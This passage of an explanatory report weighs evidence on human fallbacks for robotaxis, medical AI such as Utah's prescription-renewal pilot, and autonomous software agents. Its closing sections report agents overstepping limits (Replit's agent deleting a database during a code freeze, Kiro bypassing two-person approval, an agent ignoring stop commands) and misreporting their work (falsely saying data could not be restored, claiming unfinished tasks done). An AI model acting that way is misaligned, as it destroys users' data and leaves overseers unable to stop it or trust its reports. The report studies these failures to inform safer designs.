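The model also treats crashes as independent events once it has estimated the rate for a city and software version. That is reasonable for ordinary collisions, but a bad update or a lost network connection could affect hundreds of cars in one evening. An insurer can expect claims from 1,000 human drivers to be spread over the year, while 1,000 robotaxis running the same software may produce few claims for years and then hundreds at once. The insurer therefore needs larger reserves for the robotaxis, even if the average cost is the same.

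## What the crash records show

On city streets, Waymo's driverless cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than ordinary drivers. That doesn't show how removing a human fallback affects safety, because the alternative to a driverless car may be a car with a trained safety driver or a partially automated car supervised by its owner. Driverless cars need to be compared with each of these separately.

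| Comparison | What it can show | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars and ordinary drivers | Whether replacing human driving reduces injuries | Strong for Waymo on city streets |
| The same system with and without a safety driver | What removing the fallback does | Weak and mixed |
| Full and partial automation | Whether passengers are safer than people who supervise their own cars | Almost none |

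### Waymo and ordinary drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat. It reports that its cars had 94.8% fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death than average drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 55 crashes. This implies that average drivers would have had about 58 such crashes (55 ÷ 0.948), and that Waymo had about 3.

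| Type of crash | Expected with average drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |

The gap is too wide to be due to chance, even though three is a small number. A count of three is consistent with a long-run average of about 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction is probably between 85% and 99%.

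The expected counts come from a benchmark that Waymo built from police crash records and mileage estimates for the counties where it operates. It covers passenger vehicles on the same types of road, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, since dense areas usually have more crashes per mile.

The benchmark counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi company records one crash for its own car, so the rate per driver is the fair comparison. Counting crashes instead would nearly halve the human rate.

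Police never hear about some crashes by human drivers, so Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported and raises the benchmark to compensate. Without that adjustment, the expected count would fall from 1,024 to about 696 and the reduction from 82% to 74%. Waymo doesn't adjust the benchmark for serious injuries, so the 95% figure doesn't depend on this assumption.

San Francisco accounts for 30% of Waymo's miles but 54% of the expected injury crashes, because its benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 2.49 in Los Angeles. Without San Francisco, the overall reduction in injury crashes falls to about 73%.

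### An independent check

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, made the comparison differently for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund. Companies must report even trivial contacts to the federal regulator, so the researchers read the reports and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes in its 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas.

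Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes overall and 81% fewer injury crashes, and the injury figure is close to Waymo's own. This agreement is reassuring because the benchmarks differ so much. The IIHS benchmark for San Francisco is only 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, partly because it covers a wider area and doesn't adjust for unreported crashes. Waymo's cars still had 76% fewer injury crashes than that benchmark.

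The check is not fully independent because Waymo supplied both the mileage and the crash descriptions. IIHS president David Harkey concluded in its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

The average human driver is also a low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo says nobody knows how many miles unimpaired, attentive people drive, so it cannot calculate a comparable crash rate for them. The crash records therefore don't show whether the cars would meet the UN's benchmark of a competent and careful driver.

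### With and without a safety driver

*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compares crash rates on San Francisco's streets, excluding freeways. The driverless cars belonged to Waymo and to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The table combines Cruise's paid and unpaid services.

| Type of driving | Miles (millions) | Crashes | Crashes per million miles |
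|---|---|---|---|
| Uber drivers, 2020 | 139.0 | 2,158 | 15.5 |
| Automated cars with a safety driver | 9.2 | 145 | 15.7 |
| Waymo without a driver | 1.0 | 14 | 14.1 |
| Cruise without a driver | 0.7 | 44 | 60.5 |

The supervised cars crashed about as often as Uber drivers. Cruise's driverless cars crashed almost four times as often as the supervised cars, and Waymo's crashed slightly less often than the supervised cars. These rates don't establish that removing the driver was dangerous for Cruise or harmless for Waymo, because the supervised rate pools cars from Waymo, Cruise, Lyft and Zoox, whose systems were at different stages. It doesn't show how Cruise's cars did with a driver. Waymo's driverless cars also had only 14 crashes, so their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from half the supervised rate to 50% above it.

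Most of these crashes were minor. Cruise's driverless cars had two injury crashes, or 2.8 per million miles, compared with 2.5 for the supervised cars. Two crashes are too few to show whether the extra collisions led to more injuries. Cruise ended driverless operation in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path.

Crash types give conflicting hints about what safety drivers contribute. In the IIHS data, the automated car was the striking vehicle in 17 of 105 crashes without a safety driver (16%) and 1 of 41 with one (2%). A useful safety driver would produce this pattern, because they can brake before hitting something but can do little about being hit. Including 12 more crashes in which the car had both a safety driver and a remote operator raises the second figure to 4 of 53 (8%), which weakens the contrast.

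Federal data on sideswipes between vehicles going the same way suggest the opposite. *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation* (Espeland, 2026), a presentation from the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, reports that the automated car struck the other vehicle in 8 of 242 such crashes without a safety driver (3%) and in 10 of 61 with one (16%). In eight of those ten, the safety driver had deliberately switched off the automation. Some of these drivers may have steered into another car, which would count towards e in the exposure formula. Others may have taken over because a collision was already unavoidable.

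Even a record from a single company would be hard to interpret, because companies remove the driver only when they think the software is good enough. A lower crash rate afterwards could come entirely from better software. To isolate the driver's effect, a company would have to run the same software on the same routes with and without a driver, or simulate what would have happened if the driver had not intervened, as Waymo did with its 2019 software.

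### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla could provide a more direct comparison because it launched its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with safety monitors aboard and later removed them from some cars. EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) reports that most of the service's early driving was supervised and that the removals began in January 2026.

Fortune (2026) counted 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles up to mid-January, about one every 57,000 miles. Electrek, reporting on an earlier part of that period, noted that the monitor had a finger on a switch that could stop the car, and that there were no data on how many crashes the monitors had prevented. The share of potential crashes that monitors prevented is therefore unknown, as is the rate at which the cars would have crashed without them.

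For driving without monitors, there are mileage totals but no matching crash counts. In July 2026 Tesla claimed 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). At the earlier rate, the cars would have had about seven crashes over that distance. But the earlier count included minor crashes, which Tesla may not consider notable, so the claim doesn't show that the cars improved.

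Tesla announced in September that the total had passed one million miles (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) then described eight crashes in the first two months of service for the Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi. Eight crashes would match the earlier rate if the Cybercabs had driven about 460,000 miles, and would be double that rate if they had driven half as far.

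Tesla could settle much of this by publishing crashes and miles separately for cars with and without human monitors. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that voluntarily publishes the driverless mileage data researchers need.

### Full and partial automation

It is even harder to compare a robotaxi passenger with the owner of a partially automated car, because the crash reports that Palit and colleagues analysed do not include the mileage data needed to compare level 2 with level 4.

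Tesla publishes crash rates for FSD (Supervised), but Senator Markey's office warns that they may miss some of the worst crashes. If a crash destroys the car's communications equipment, the car sends Tesla no data.

The two kinds of car also drive on different roads. Owners use partial automation heavily on highways, while almost all of Waymo's published record comes from city streets. In a critical blog post, *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, Motorhead (2026) says that the share of FSD miles driven off the highway rose from 36% to 42% in a year and that crashes rose faster than miles. The change in roads could account for part of the rise in crashes per mile. If a system had one crash per million miles on highways and four elsewhere, the same shift would raise its average from 2.08 to 2.26, or by 9%, with no change in the software.

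### Comparing crash types without mileage

Even when companies publish no mileage, researchers can compare the types of crash that driverless and human-driven vehicles have, as Jang (2026) did in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*. The human data came from a national sample of police-reported crashes between 2021 and 2024. Jang used an AI model to sort the companies' written crash descriptions into the same categories, and repeated the comparison with several definitions of a crash worth reporting to the police.

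Two differences between driverless and human crashes held under every definition. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, such as a left turn in front of oncoming traffic, made up less than half as large a share of driverless crashes as of human ones. For crashes with no other vehicle involved, such as running off the road, the driverless share was between a fifth and just over half of the human share.

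A smaller share doesn't necessarily mean fewer crashes. If a car had ten times as many crashes of every type, the shares would stay the same. If it had the usual number of turning crashes but many more rear-end ones, turning crashes would make up a smaller share of the total.

Jang also used quasi-induced exposure, which uses the drivers who were not at fault in crashes to estimate how much each kind of vehicle is on the road. The method assumes that at-fault drivers hit other vehicles roughly at random. If 10% of the vehicles hit from behind are taxis, then taxis probably make up about 10% of traffic. If taxis also make up 20% of the vehicles that hit another from behind, a taxi is about twice as likely as an average vehicle to rear-end someone.

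In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit another vehicle from behind about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them, a ratio of 0.121. The ratio for human drivers is 1, because every such crash between two of them has one striking and one struck vehicle.

The ratio would be misleading if driverless cars braked so abruptly that other drivers hit them more often than usual. If braking doubled how often they were hit, the corrected ratio would be about 0.24, still far below 1. Jang found no sign of this, as driverless cars were not unusually likely to be stationary when hit from behind. This evidence is weak, though, because a car that brakes abruptly may still be moving when it is hit.

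Teoh and colleagues' mileage data provide better evidence. Per mile, Waymo's cars hit another vehicle from behind 91% less often than human drivers did, and were hit from behind 40% less often. The 40% figure is uncertain because it rests on only 13 crashes, but it doesn't support the idea that Waymo's cars attract rear-end collisions. Waymo's cars were the striking vehicle in 2 crashes and the struck vehicle in 13, a ratio of 0.15, which is close to Jang's.

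A robotaxi's careful driving does less to prevent crashes that other people cause. Waymo's injury crashes between vehicles at intersections are 96% below the benchmark, but its front-to-rear injury crashes are only 48% below it and now make up nearly half of all its injury crashes.

### Riders and everyone else

Waymo counts a crash as an injury crash if it hurts anybody, inside or outside its car. A human-driven car always has at least one person who could be hurt, but 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS sample were empty. Fewer people in the car means fewer injuries even if the collisions are just as violent. Driverless crashes appear less likely to injure somebody than human crashes, and Jang estimated that empty cars account for about 42% of that difference.

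Driving without passengers reduces total injuries, but it doesn't make the car any safer to ride in. Airbags are a better guide to a passenger's risk, because they deploy whether or not anyone is in the seat. Those in Waymo's cars deployed in 0.05 crashes per million miles, 95% below the benchmark of 1.06. This suggests that Waymo's passengers face far fewer violent impacts than people in ordinary cars.

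People in other vehicles benefit less. Subtracting these figures from the rates for airbag deployment in any vehicle gives the rate of crashes in which only another vehicle's airbags deployed. That rate was about 0.24 per million miles, roughly 56% below the benchmark of 0.55.

Waymo also reports 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, 86% fewer with cyclists and 82% fewer with motorcyclists. The IIHS study found no clear difference for cyclists, but its sample included only three such crashes.

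These totals omit some harm. Waymo excludes crashes in which nothing touched its vehicle, because police databases also leave out untouched vehicles. If a robotaxi stops suddenly and two cars behind it collide with each other, that crash isn't counted. The totals also omit any harm to a patient whose ambulance gets stuck behind stalled robotaxis, as could have happened in the San Francisco blackout.

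### New software and company reports

Waymo's crash record combines many versions of its software. In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), MIT researcher Bryan Reimer says that constant changes make it difficult to draw firm conclusions from past miles. More than 80% of the miles date from January 2025 or later, so old software is not the main problem. But the average still cannot show how safe the cars will be after the next update, or in a city with snow, which none of the published data cover.

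Companies write the crash reports, and their wording can influence researchers. Jang instructed an AI model to judge which vehicle struck the other only from where they made contact. The recorded contact points showed that the automated car was the striking vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model identified only 7 of these from the companies' descriptions. Jang therefore used the recorded contact points to calculate the rear-end ratio.

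Companies also fill in the same form differently. Waymo enters "none" for the operator of a driverless car, while Cruise entered a remote operator. A researcher who searched Jang's data only for "none" would find 455 Waymo crashes and one from another company, and could mistake Waymo's record for the whole industry's.

### Why deaths remain uncertain

In the IIHS study, 4,895 vehicles driven by humans were involved in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 vehicles per 100 million miles. At that rate, about six Waymo cars would have been involved in fatal crashes over the company's 271.3 million miles.

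Two cars in the same fatal crash count twice, so that figure isn't the same as six deaths. Palit and colleagues put US road deaths in 2023 at 40,990, and Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, which gives 1.28 deaths per 100 million miles, or about 3.5 over Waymo's distance. This estimate is rougher because the national rate includes freeways and country roads.

Waymo does not publish a separate figure for fatal crashes because, it says, it hasn't driven far enough for the result to be statistically meaningful. Any fatal crashes are included in its roughly three crashes with a serious injury or worse, so there could have been zero to three, provided that no police reports are missing. At the human rate, its cars would be expected to have six fatal crashes over the same distance, with a 2% chance of having no more than one and a 15% chance of having no more than three. Zero or one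 would be good evidence that Waymo's rate is lower, but three would not settle the question.

### California bars Waymo from freeways

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating or testing its driverless cars on the state's freeways. A spokesperson told KQED that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering active construction zones (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026). Six days earlier, three of them had driven into a closed section of Highway 101 near Burlingame. The DMV also cited a Waymo that appeared to try to get around police cars that were slowing traffic.

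Waymo's cars had also entered construction zones in May. The company paused freeway rides, made changes and gradually resumed them from late July, but its cars kept entering the zones. After the November order, it stopped driverless freeway rides in its other markets. Waymo said the recent incidents caused no injuries or collisions, and Paoletto (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the company was working with officials to resume freeway rides.

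The safety record covers only surface streets, so the order doesn't contradict it. Waymo says it has too few freeway miles for a statistical comparison. Even if the record included freeways, a serious hazard could barely affect the average. If cars entered a closed construction zone once every million freeway miles, for example, and one entry in 50 injured a worker, that would add 0.02 injury crashes per million miles, or 3% of Waymo's current surface-street rate of 0.67.

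After 10 million miles, the cars would have made ten such entries, with an 82% chance that nobody had been hurt. After 500 million miles, the company could expect to have injured ten workers. An absence of injuries so far is therefore weak evidence that the entries are harmless. The risk also falls on a small group of people, who work on foot beside fast traffic.

Such a hazard is more urgent when cars share software, because every car can make the same mistake, as three Waymos did at one site. The repeated entries also showed that the first corrections had not worked.

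A reasonable objection to the order is that people who would have taken a Waymo on the freeway may now ride in human-driven cars, which also crash on freeways and enter construction zones. The DMV's statement gives no human rate for comparison. If Waymo's freeway crash rate is as far below the human rate as its surface-street rate is, the order could cause more injuries than it prevents. But Waymo has not shown that its freeway rate is that low, and the DMV had identified a specific fault that the company might be able to correct.

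A closed lane is usually easy for a driver to see, so this may be one of the visible failures that safety drivers correct before they become recorded crashes. Waymo has kept testing on freeways since the order, but with specialists behind the wheel.

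## Medical systems and software agents that act without approval

Mistakes by medical systems and software agents can stay hidden for longer than a car crash, which is usually obvious at once. A missed disease may not be discovered for years, and a software agent can delete a folder that its owner doesn't try to open until the following month. A delay gives people more time to correct a mistake before it causes harm, but only if somebody has a reason to look for it. When a system acts without approval, the user may be the only person left to notice, and may not recognise the mistake or be able to undo it.

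### Eye screening without an eye doctor

Diabetes can damage the retina for years before the patient notices any change in their sight. In 2018, IDx-DR became the first AI system that US regulators allowed to screen for this damage without a clinician interpreting the images. Staff at a primary care clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another test in a year. The trial behind that decision analysed 819 people. The software detected 87% of those with more than mild disease and cleared 91% of the others.

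Suppose 1,000 people take this test and 100 of them have the disease. The software refers 87 of the 100, along with 81 healthy people. A specialist examines everyone referred, so the false alarms waste time and cause worry but should rarely lead to treatment. The other 13 people with the disease go home with an all-clear that no clinician has checked. The human fallback therefore still covers false alarms but no longer covers missed cases, which are more harmful.

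A clinician could review the all-clears too, but would have to look at photographs of 832 people to find the 13 missed cases. If the clinician caught half of them, about one review in 130 would help a patient. People are bad at searching for such rare events. The clinician would also see the same photographs as the software, so both would miss any damage outside the frame.

Annual screening gives the software another chance to detect the disease in the 13 patients it missed. It would miss only about two of them again if the second result were independent of the first, but whatever hid the damage once may hide it again, although the disease also becomes easier to see as it advances. A patient who feels reassured and skips the next appointment loses that chance of detection.

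In the meantime, the clinic's records would show no failures among these patients. The trial could count missed cases only because specialists had graded images of everyone, including the people the software cleared. An ordinary clinic doesn't grade everyone's images this way, so a low number of reported misses is weak evidence that the software misses few cases.

A clinician's review can also make a diagnosis worse. Doctronic, a US company that offers AI health advice, compared its system with clinicians in 500 urgent-care telehealth consultations. The AI and the clinician gave the same leading diagnosis in 81% of cases, and expert reviewers rated the AI's performance superior in 36.1% of the mismatches, according to the company's proposal in Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). In about 34 of the 95 mismatches, a clinician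 who overruled the AI might therefore have replaced a better answer with a worse one, which would count towards e in the exposure formula. However, the company was studying its own product, and the study doesn't show that the matching diagnoses were right, because the AI and the clinician can make the same mistake.

### Insulin pumps with the patient as fallback

An automated insulin delivery system connects a glucose sensor under the skin to an insulin pump, and software adjusts the dose every few minutes. The patient still replaces the parts, usually enters meals, and has to respond to alarms. Like the driver of a partially automated car, the patient is both the user and the fallback, but has to be available day and night.

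Automating routine decisions can still help. In a six-month US trial published in 2019, people using an automatic insulin dosing system went from spending 61% of the time in their target glucose range to 71%. A comparison group with sensors and pumps but no automatic dosing stayed at 59%.

Automated insulin systems cannot make a patient safe just by stopping. Too much insulin can cause dangerously low glucose, but somebody with type 1 diabetes who receives none can become seriously ill within hours. If the sensor signal drops out, a system will typically return to a preset background dose and alert the patient. This is reasonable for a while because an ordinary pump would deliver a similar dose, but the preset dose doesn't adjust for meals or exercise.

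An insulin overdose can also leave the patient unable to act as the fallback, because low glucose causes confusion and eventually unconsciousness. The patient may therefore become less able to respond as the danger grows. If a faulty sensor reads too high, the pump may deliver too much insulin without sounding an alarm, and a sleeping patient may not notice the symptoms. A risk estimate that treats the patient as an independent safeguard would be too low.

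Sensor errors can affect many people at once. In November 2025, Abbott warned that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors could give falsely low readings, which might lead patients to eat unnecessary sugar or skip insulin. It traced the problem to one production line and estimated that about three million sensors in the US were affected. It had received reports of 736 serious injuries and seven deaths worldwide that might be linked to the fault. Many people use these sensors without an automated pump, so the figures don't measure the risk of automated dosing. A plausible but wrong reading is hard to catch because a patient who trusts the sensor has little reason to do the finger-prick test that would reveal the error.

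### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is testing whether AI can renew prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. Doctronic's system went live there in January 2026. It covers 192 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that Utah waived the requirements and the US drug regulator signalled it would not intervene.

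A patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or label. The system checks a national prescription database, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent tests. It can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, or refer the patient to a doctor. It cannot start a new drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances.

Under the original agreement, a doctor had to review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reached a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors would review every decision afterwards, and from then on they would review 5–10% of renewals each month.

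The state later made the first threshold stricter. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the system could previously advance after 250 prescriptions in total, but now each group of medicines needs its own 250, and the office must approve the move. In January, Fortune (2026) had already described a threshold for each category. If the groups match the nine drug classes in the original list, doctors will have to review at least 2,250 renewals before the system can handle every group alone.

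Separate thresholds matter because a shared total could consist mostly of common, low-risk drugs. Even if 250 renewals were spread evenly over nine groups, doctors would see only about 28 from each, too few to reveal an occasional mistake with blood thinners. The state also removed two drugs, butalbital and flecainide, from the list.

Reviewing 250 renewals cannot rule out rare errors. If one renewal in 100 contained a dangerous mistake, the chance of finding none in 250 would be 8%. At one in 1,000, it would be 78%. Doctronic's founders told Fortune that tens of thousands of patients could use the system in its first year. At one dangerous mistake per 1,000 renewals, 30,000 renewals would include about 30.

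### What the reviewing doctors found

Seven months after the launch, the system was still in its first phase, Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports. The published results therefore describe a supervised system, like a robotaxi record made with a safety driver. They cover the first five months and come from a small sample. Per 1,000 requests, they work out as follows:

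| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal and the first doctor agreed | 655 |
| AI recommended renewal and the first doctor wanted more information | 65 |
| AI referred the patient and the doctor agreed | 193 |
| AI referred the patient and the doctor thought this too cautious | 87 |

A second doctor reviewed the questioned renewals in the second row and usually thought the first doctor had been too strict. For 97% of the AI's recommendations, at least one of the two doctors considered a renewal appropriate. For the other 3%, about 22 per 1,000 requests, neither doctor considered it appropriate on the information available. Without prior review, all 65 questioned renewals per 1,000 requests would have gone to the pharmacy, including those 22.

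Most of the 22 cases might have caused no harm. About three months into the pilot, the state reported in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it had heard of no serious safety incidents and that Doctronic rated the disagreements from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". According to slides from the State of Utah, reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. But the reviewing doctors worked with Doctronic, and the state has since begun an independent evaluation.

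The doctors judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered, so even independent reviewers could make the same mistakes. If the system failed to ask about a fainting spell, or the patient misunderstood the question, a reviewer reading the answers might also approve the renewal. A better test would have a doctor interview some patients separately and compare the decisions.

The American College of Physicians argues that agreement rates alone don't show that the tool is safe to use independently, because a refill request can reveal a worsening condition or a need for follow-up. Doctronic leaves it to patients to tell the doctor who wrote the original prescription about the renewal, so that doctor may not know about it (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2026). The company updates a medication database that doctors' record systems can consult, but a doctor has to check it to learn of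 the renewal.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and in April it called for the pilot's suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a doctor was reviewing every refill. That answers the concern about patients in the first phase, but not about what happens when the reviews stop.

Some checks would remain after that. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from AI and refer it to a doctor, and patients can request human review. Doctors' later reviews could also prevent harm, since a patient who takes the wrong medicine for a few days may be fine if somebody calls them in time. Reviewing 10% of renewals is better at finding repeated faults than at protecting a particular patient, because a single mistake has only a 10% chance of being in the sample, while a fault that affects 20 patients has an 88% chance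 of appearing at least once.

Every renewal will still carry a licensed doctor's name, even when that doctor approved only the general procedure and never saw the case. The name gives an injured patient someone to hold responsible, but it doesn't add a check on the individual renewal.

### When referral is safe

The Utah office counts a referral as the tool working correctly. A referral is a safe state if the patient can wait, a clinician is available, and the clinician receives enough information to decide. If those conditions hold, the system's 87 overcautious referrals per 1,000 requests are mostly an inconvenience. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes the state calling overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system.

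The same referral may be unsafe for a patient who has two tablets left. Apixaban, a blood thinner on Utah's list, helps prevent strokes in people with an irregular heartbeat, and stopping it suddenly raises their risk. For that patient, a short emergency supply while a doctor reviews the case may be safer than a full renewal or a refusal. Patients in rural areas with few doctors may also wait longer than the designers expect.

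Doctronic says it can tune the system to refer fewer patients. That would help some of the 87 who don't need a doctor, but it could also approve some of the 193 who do. If it halved the unnecessary referrals and removed 5% of the necessary ones, about 44 patients would get their medicine faster and about 10 would miss a review they needed. Whether that is an improvement depends on how serious those 10 cases are, which an agreement rate doesn't measure.

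Utah has since approved other medical pilots. One handles psychiatric refills and, according to the Utah Department of Commerce, has fixed rules for when the AI must stop and hand the patient to a clinician. Another, run by Nolla Health, lets AI diagnose and treat mild acne. Two doctors must approve each prescription at first, and the company cannot apply to relax this requirement until the AI and doctors agree at least 95% of the time and the AI has missed no mandatory stops. Acne creams are less dangerous than many drugs on Doctronic's list, but the AI makes the first diagnosis, so there is no earlier doctor's decision to rely on.

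### Failures in 695 incidents

Software agents can send emails, run code and spend money for their users. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines how these agents fail, using two public incident databases with 3,754 records in total. Wang, Zhu and colleagues searched for 98 named products, an "agentic" tag, and the words "agent" or "bot" in titles. After they removed duplicates and cases that involved no agent, no failure or no interaction with people, 695 incidents from 2016 to 2026 remained.

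The researchers classified an incident as low autonomy if a person was involved in each contribution the AI made, as in an ordinary chat, and as high autonomy if the agent took the lead while the person delegated, approved or observed. They classified 453 incidents as low autonomy and 242 as high. Two researchers built the categories from a random sample of 200 incidents and revised them over more than 16 rounds. The two agreed closely when they classified 139 incidents separately.

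They found 12 kinds of failure, and one incident could involve several.

| Kind of failure | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| People don't know they are dealing with AI, or what its role is | 63 | 25 |
| People can't tell where information came from | 184 | 40 |
| Users can't see what the agent is doing | 19 | 19 |
| Users can't easily pause, redirect or limit it | 45 | 36 |
| The agent goes beyond what the user delegated | 170 | 91 |
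| Nobody notices an error before it has effects | 114 | 38 |
| Somebody sees the failure but has no time to stop it | 6 | 54 |
| An attempt to stop it or hand over to a person fails | 25 | 17 |
| Nobody can undo or properly correct the harm | 22 | 20 |
| Behaviour drifts over repeated use | 43 | 13 |
| Old permissions extend to new activities | 16 | 28 |
| Users become dependent on the agent | 49 | 5 |

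Every kind of failure occurred at both low and high autonomy, but its form differed. When nobody could repair the harm at low autonomy, the problem was usually something the AI had written. For example, Microsoft's Copilot falsely described a journalist as the perpetrator of crimes he had reported on, and the correction lasted three days. At high autonomy, the problem was an action the agent had taken. While clearing one project's cache, Google's Antigravity agent deleted a user's entire drive partition with a command that bypassed the recycle bin.

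Failures also affected people who had never used the agent. While testing what it could do with a booking system, one agent removed another customer from a waiting list and could not restore their place. That customer could not have acted as a fallback because they could not see or stop the agent.

The sharpest contrast is in lack of time, which appears in 22% of the high-autonomy incidents and 1% of the others. In one case, a coding agent deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds. In another, a user saw an agent deleting her emails and repeatedly sent it stop commands from her phone, but they didn't work. The agent had deleted more than 200 emails by the time she ran to her computer and ended the process.

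Like the 1,901 incidents described earlier, these cases don't show how often failures happen. Wang and colleagues also checked 280 of the records their search had left out and found 23 that belonged in the study, which suggests the search missed about 230 in total. All 23 fit the existing categories.

The finding that all 12 kinds occur at both levels of autonomy partly reflects the method, because the researchers developed the categories from a collection of mostly low-autonomy cases. Most high-autonomy incidents are also recent, so newer products and changing news coverage may explain some of the differences. The databases don't record whether an action was reversible or how many steps followed the last human input, so the conclusions about reach and reversibility come from comparing individual cases, not from counts. They still explain convincingly how harm can spread, because an agent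 that can only produce text cannot delete a drive by itself.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told it to make no more changes, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than a thousand executives and companies.

The freeze was an instruction and did not remove the agent's permission to delete the data. Wang and colleagues compare a prohibition typed into a prompt to a request that the agent weighs against others. A database rule blocking the agent's deletion commands would have worked however the agent interpreted the conversation. The agent could also have worked on a separate test copy, which Replit made standard after the incident.

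The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the database. He tried anyway, and the restore worked. If he had believed the agent, he might have lost the data even though a recovery method existed.

Other agents have given false reports too. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, gave agents email accounts, storage and the ability to run commands, and let 20 researchers test them for two weeks. In several cases, an agent reported completing a task that it had not completed. One reported deleting confidential information that was still accessible. The researchers were trying to break the agents, so the study doesn't give a failure rate for ordinary use. But relying on an agent's own report creates the same problem as in the Yokohama case, where the station equipment received a confirmation from wires that didn't control the motors. Checking the database or mailbox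 directly provides better evidence.

### Approving every action or only irreversible ones

Many coding agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of these requests. It also found that new users let the agent approve its own actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%.

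A high approval rate can come from careful or careless review. If 7% of requests were bad, users who rejected exactly those would approve 93%, but so would users who rejected 7% at random. Planting known errors, as suggested earlier for human reviewers, would measure the share of errors users catch. Automatic approval is clearer evidence, because nobody reviews individual actions beforehand in sessions that use it.

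Approving every action lets users stop mistakes early, including harmless-looking steps that can add up to a harmful result, but frequent requests take up time and attention. In an invented example, an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 200 are irreversible, and 1% of each kind are mistakes. A reversible mistake takes ten minutes to fix, and an irreversible one loses the user 100 hours. A user who reviews every action spends five seconds on each and catches half the mistakes. A user who reviews only the irreversible actions spends 30 seconds on each and catches 90% of the mistakes among them.

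| Cost in hours | Review everything | Review irreversible actions only |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing | 14 | 2 |
| Reversible mistakes | 8 | 16 |
| Irreversible mistakes | 100 | 20 |
| Total | 122 | 38 |

Reviewing only irreversible actions takes under a third as many total hours here as reviewing everything, even though it lets through twice as many reversible mistakes. The result depends on the assumption that people review more carefully when they have fewer requests. If they caught only half the mistakes either way, the total would be 118 hours, almost the same as for reviewing everything.

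It also depends on recognising irreversible actions in advance. If the software wrongly labelled half of them as reversible, nobody would review those, and the total would rise to 127 hours. Such mistakes are realistic. The Antigravity user lost a drive through clearing a cache, an action that sounds harmless. The agent that deleted a database in nine seconds used an access token whose owner had issued it for managing web domains and did not realise it also allowed deletion. Classifying an action by the most damaging thing its permissions allow is therefore safer than relying on the agent's description of it.

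Some reversible actions become irreversible if nobody notices them in time. A company that keeps backups for 30 days cannot undo a deletion it notices on day 31. The coding service Lovable generated a faulty access check that blocked authorized users and admitted unauthorized ones. The fault went into more than 170 applications, one of which exposed 18,697 user records. A programmer could have corrected the code at any time, but that would not have made the records private again. Other actions, such as sending an email or exporting customer data, are irreversible from the start.

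For routine work with good backups, it is usually better to require approval only for irreversible actions. Reviewing every step makes more sense for a short task, an unfamiliar agent, or a system whose owner doesn't know what the agent can damage. Either way, approval is a safeguard only if the agent can't supply it itself. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access while fixing a bug, which let it bypass the usual two-person approval for changes. It deleted and recreated the environment it was working on, and a cloud service in mainland China was down for about 13 hours.

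## Designs that reduce users' exposure

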